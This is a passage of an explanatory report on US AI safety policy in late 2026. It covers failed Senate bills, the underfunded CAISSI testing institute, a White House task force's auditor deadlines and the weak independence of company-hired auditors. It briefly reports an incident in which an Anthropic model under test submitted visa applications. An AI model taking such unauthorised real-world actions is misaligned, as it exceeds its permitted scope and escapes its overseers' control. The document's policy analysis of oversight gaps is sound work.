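Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would reportedly have made AI safety reviews mandatory. He requested unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if even one senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. This was unsurprising, because Cruz had led the push for a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. His objection doesn't show what most senators thought of the bill, because they never voted on it.

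Two other efforts had run into trouble that month. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried the same shortcut for his AI Emergency Button Act, and it failed too, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a more ambitious draft from a group of Senate negotiators, which would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The negotiations had stalled by the day of the Accord, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

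The companies' general positions don't clearly show where they stood on Warner's bill. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national rules less than three weeks earlier, and in June Anthropic had proposed a power to block releases. But wanting a law didn't commit either company to supporting a particular bill, especially one that might leave state laws in place. The Accord also made it easier for a senator to argue that legislation could wait, because the companies had just promised to do much of the work themselves.

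### CAISSI and the White House

With no new law, the government still depended on CAISSI to test models. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the institute was in poor shape. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Martin cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025, about 800 times CAISSI's annual budget.

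The institute also had no permanent director. The head of NIST was still doing the job after the resignation in July. The institute had not resumed publishing research after officials told it to stop in June, which made it very hard for outsiders to know what it had been doing with its access to unreleased models.

The new finding was that CAISSI officials, who work for the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. The evidence for this arrangement is thin, but nobody has publicly denied it.

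Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would fill these jobs. An official could also exaggerate a finding to punish a company. Officials had complained about Anthropic's attitude during the June dispute over Fable.

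Others told the AP that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Greater prominence is plausible, because the testers had little say in June when cabinet members argued over Fable. The case for more money is weaker, since Congress controls the budget and an informal conversation doesn't change it.

The two readings can both be true, because an institute can become more influential and less independent at the same time. Publishing its findings would be the best protection, since outsiders could notice if a conclusion didn't match the test results. A formal reporting line would also help, because if an official asks for a change in an informal conversation, there may be no record for Congress to request.

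### The December deadlines

On 4 October, Trump had announced an AI policy task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

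At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the Accord. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

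| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

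Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. It does add some, because anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, whereas nobody could have checked whether Meta did "believe" in having one. The deadlines also fall before the task force's 120 days end in mid-February, so companies have a reason to look diligent while officials decide whether to recommend something tougher.

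But the deadlines apply to the easy parts. A company must hire an auditor by 31 December, though there is no deadline for the auditor to finish anything, and the board meeting is only an aim. The standards are "internal", so each company could set its own minimum. Because they are due a month after the auditor arrives, auditors may start work before there is anything specific to audit against.

### Who picks the auditor

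The Accord refers to partnering with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". In December, the White House wrote that companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Hiring means that the company chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the Accord stops it from replacing one whose report it dislikes.

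This matters more than usual because there are so few customers. If three auditing firms split the six companies equally, each firm has two clients and loses half its income if one leaves. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients risks much less by annoying one of them. The Accord that Amodei signed includes none of the remedies Anthropic had suggested in June, such as assigning evaluators at random.

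The text also doesn't specify what auditors may see. An audit could include access to the model without safeguards, training records and interviews with engineers, or it could consist only of a week spent reading company policies. The company will presumably settle this in a contract that the public never sees.

The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to send them to CAISSI, show them to customers or publish even a summary. Yet the signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence, and Zuckerberg stressed the same aim at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A report people can't read gives them little reason for confidence. SB 53's disclosure rule will require companies to release only a little information.

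A more basic limit is that an auditor can find that a company's controls worked as intended even when the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, a model two weeks from launch can break into the control systems of power stations, and its filters often fail. Suppose the company's control is a rule that a senior manager must review the test results before release. If the manager reads them, accepts the risk and signs, the auditor could truthfully say that the control worked as intended. The December phrase "monitor model safety" might cover the filters themselves, but it is too vague to be sure. Even if the auditor objected, the board could still allow the launch.

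### Auditors and government testers compared

| | Auditor under the Accord | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company being audited | US government, about $10 million a year | British government, roughly eight times as much |
| Access | Whatever the company agrees to | Voluntary, often to models with reduced safeguards | Voluntary, sometimes with filters off |
| Main question | Do the company's controls work? | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | The same |
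| Main threat to independence | Losing the client | Losing access, or pressure from the White House | Losing access |
| Who sees the findings | The board committee | The company and officials | The company and officials, with some public reports |

Company-hired auditors could get better access than government testers in some ways. A company may let a contractor stay for a year and watch how it trains a model, while AISI has sometimes had less than a week. The contractor has signed a confidentiality agreement and has no power over the company, so managers may speak more openly. This would help auditors find problems such as missing monitoring or ignored warnings, which a tester can't discover by questioning a finished model.

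The government has the advantage in assessing weapons risks. A private auditor without security clearance can confirm that a company ran its biology tests, but may not know whether they were the right ones.

Auditors probably also have more capacity than CAISSI, because the companies can pay market salaries and CAISSI can't. The same salaries could attract the institute's remaining testers. But few people are qualified to do audits, training more takes time, and six large companies had four weeks to find auditors. Some will probably sign up organisations that already test their models, in which case the deadline may change little.

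The public currently learns little from either system. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated that recent discoveries by AI companies about weaknesses in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The public has to take the word of the companies that made the discoveries and of a government whose testing institute no longer publishes. The AP contrasted this with American crash tests, whose data the government shares with the public. The claim about cryptography may well be true, and publishing details of the weaknesses could help attackers.

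An auditor and a government institute are likely to fail for different reasons, the auditor because it fears losing a client and the institute because it fears losing access or displeasing the White House. That is a good reason to have both and let each check the other. OpenAI's blueprint and the House draft would both have connected the two, and the House draft's $100 million a year is ten times the institute's current budget. The Accord brings in the auditors but gives CAISSI no role in choosing them or reading their reports.
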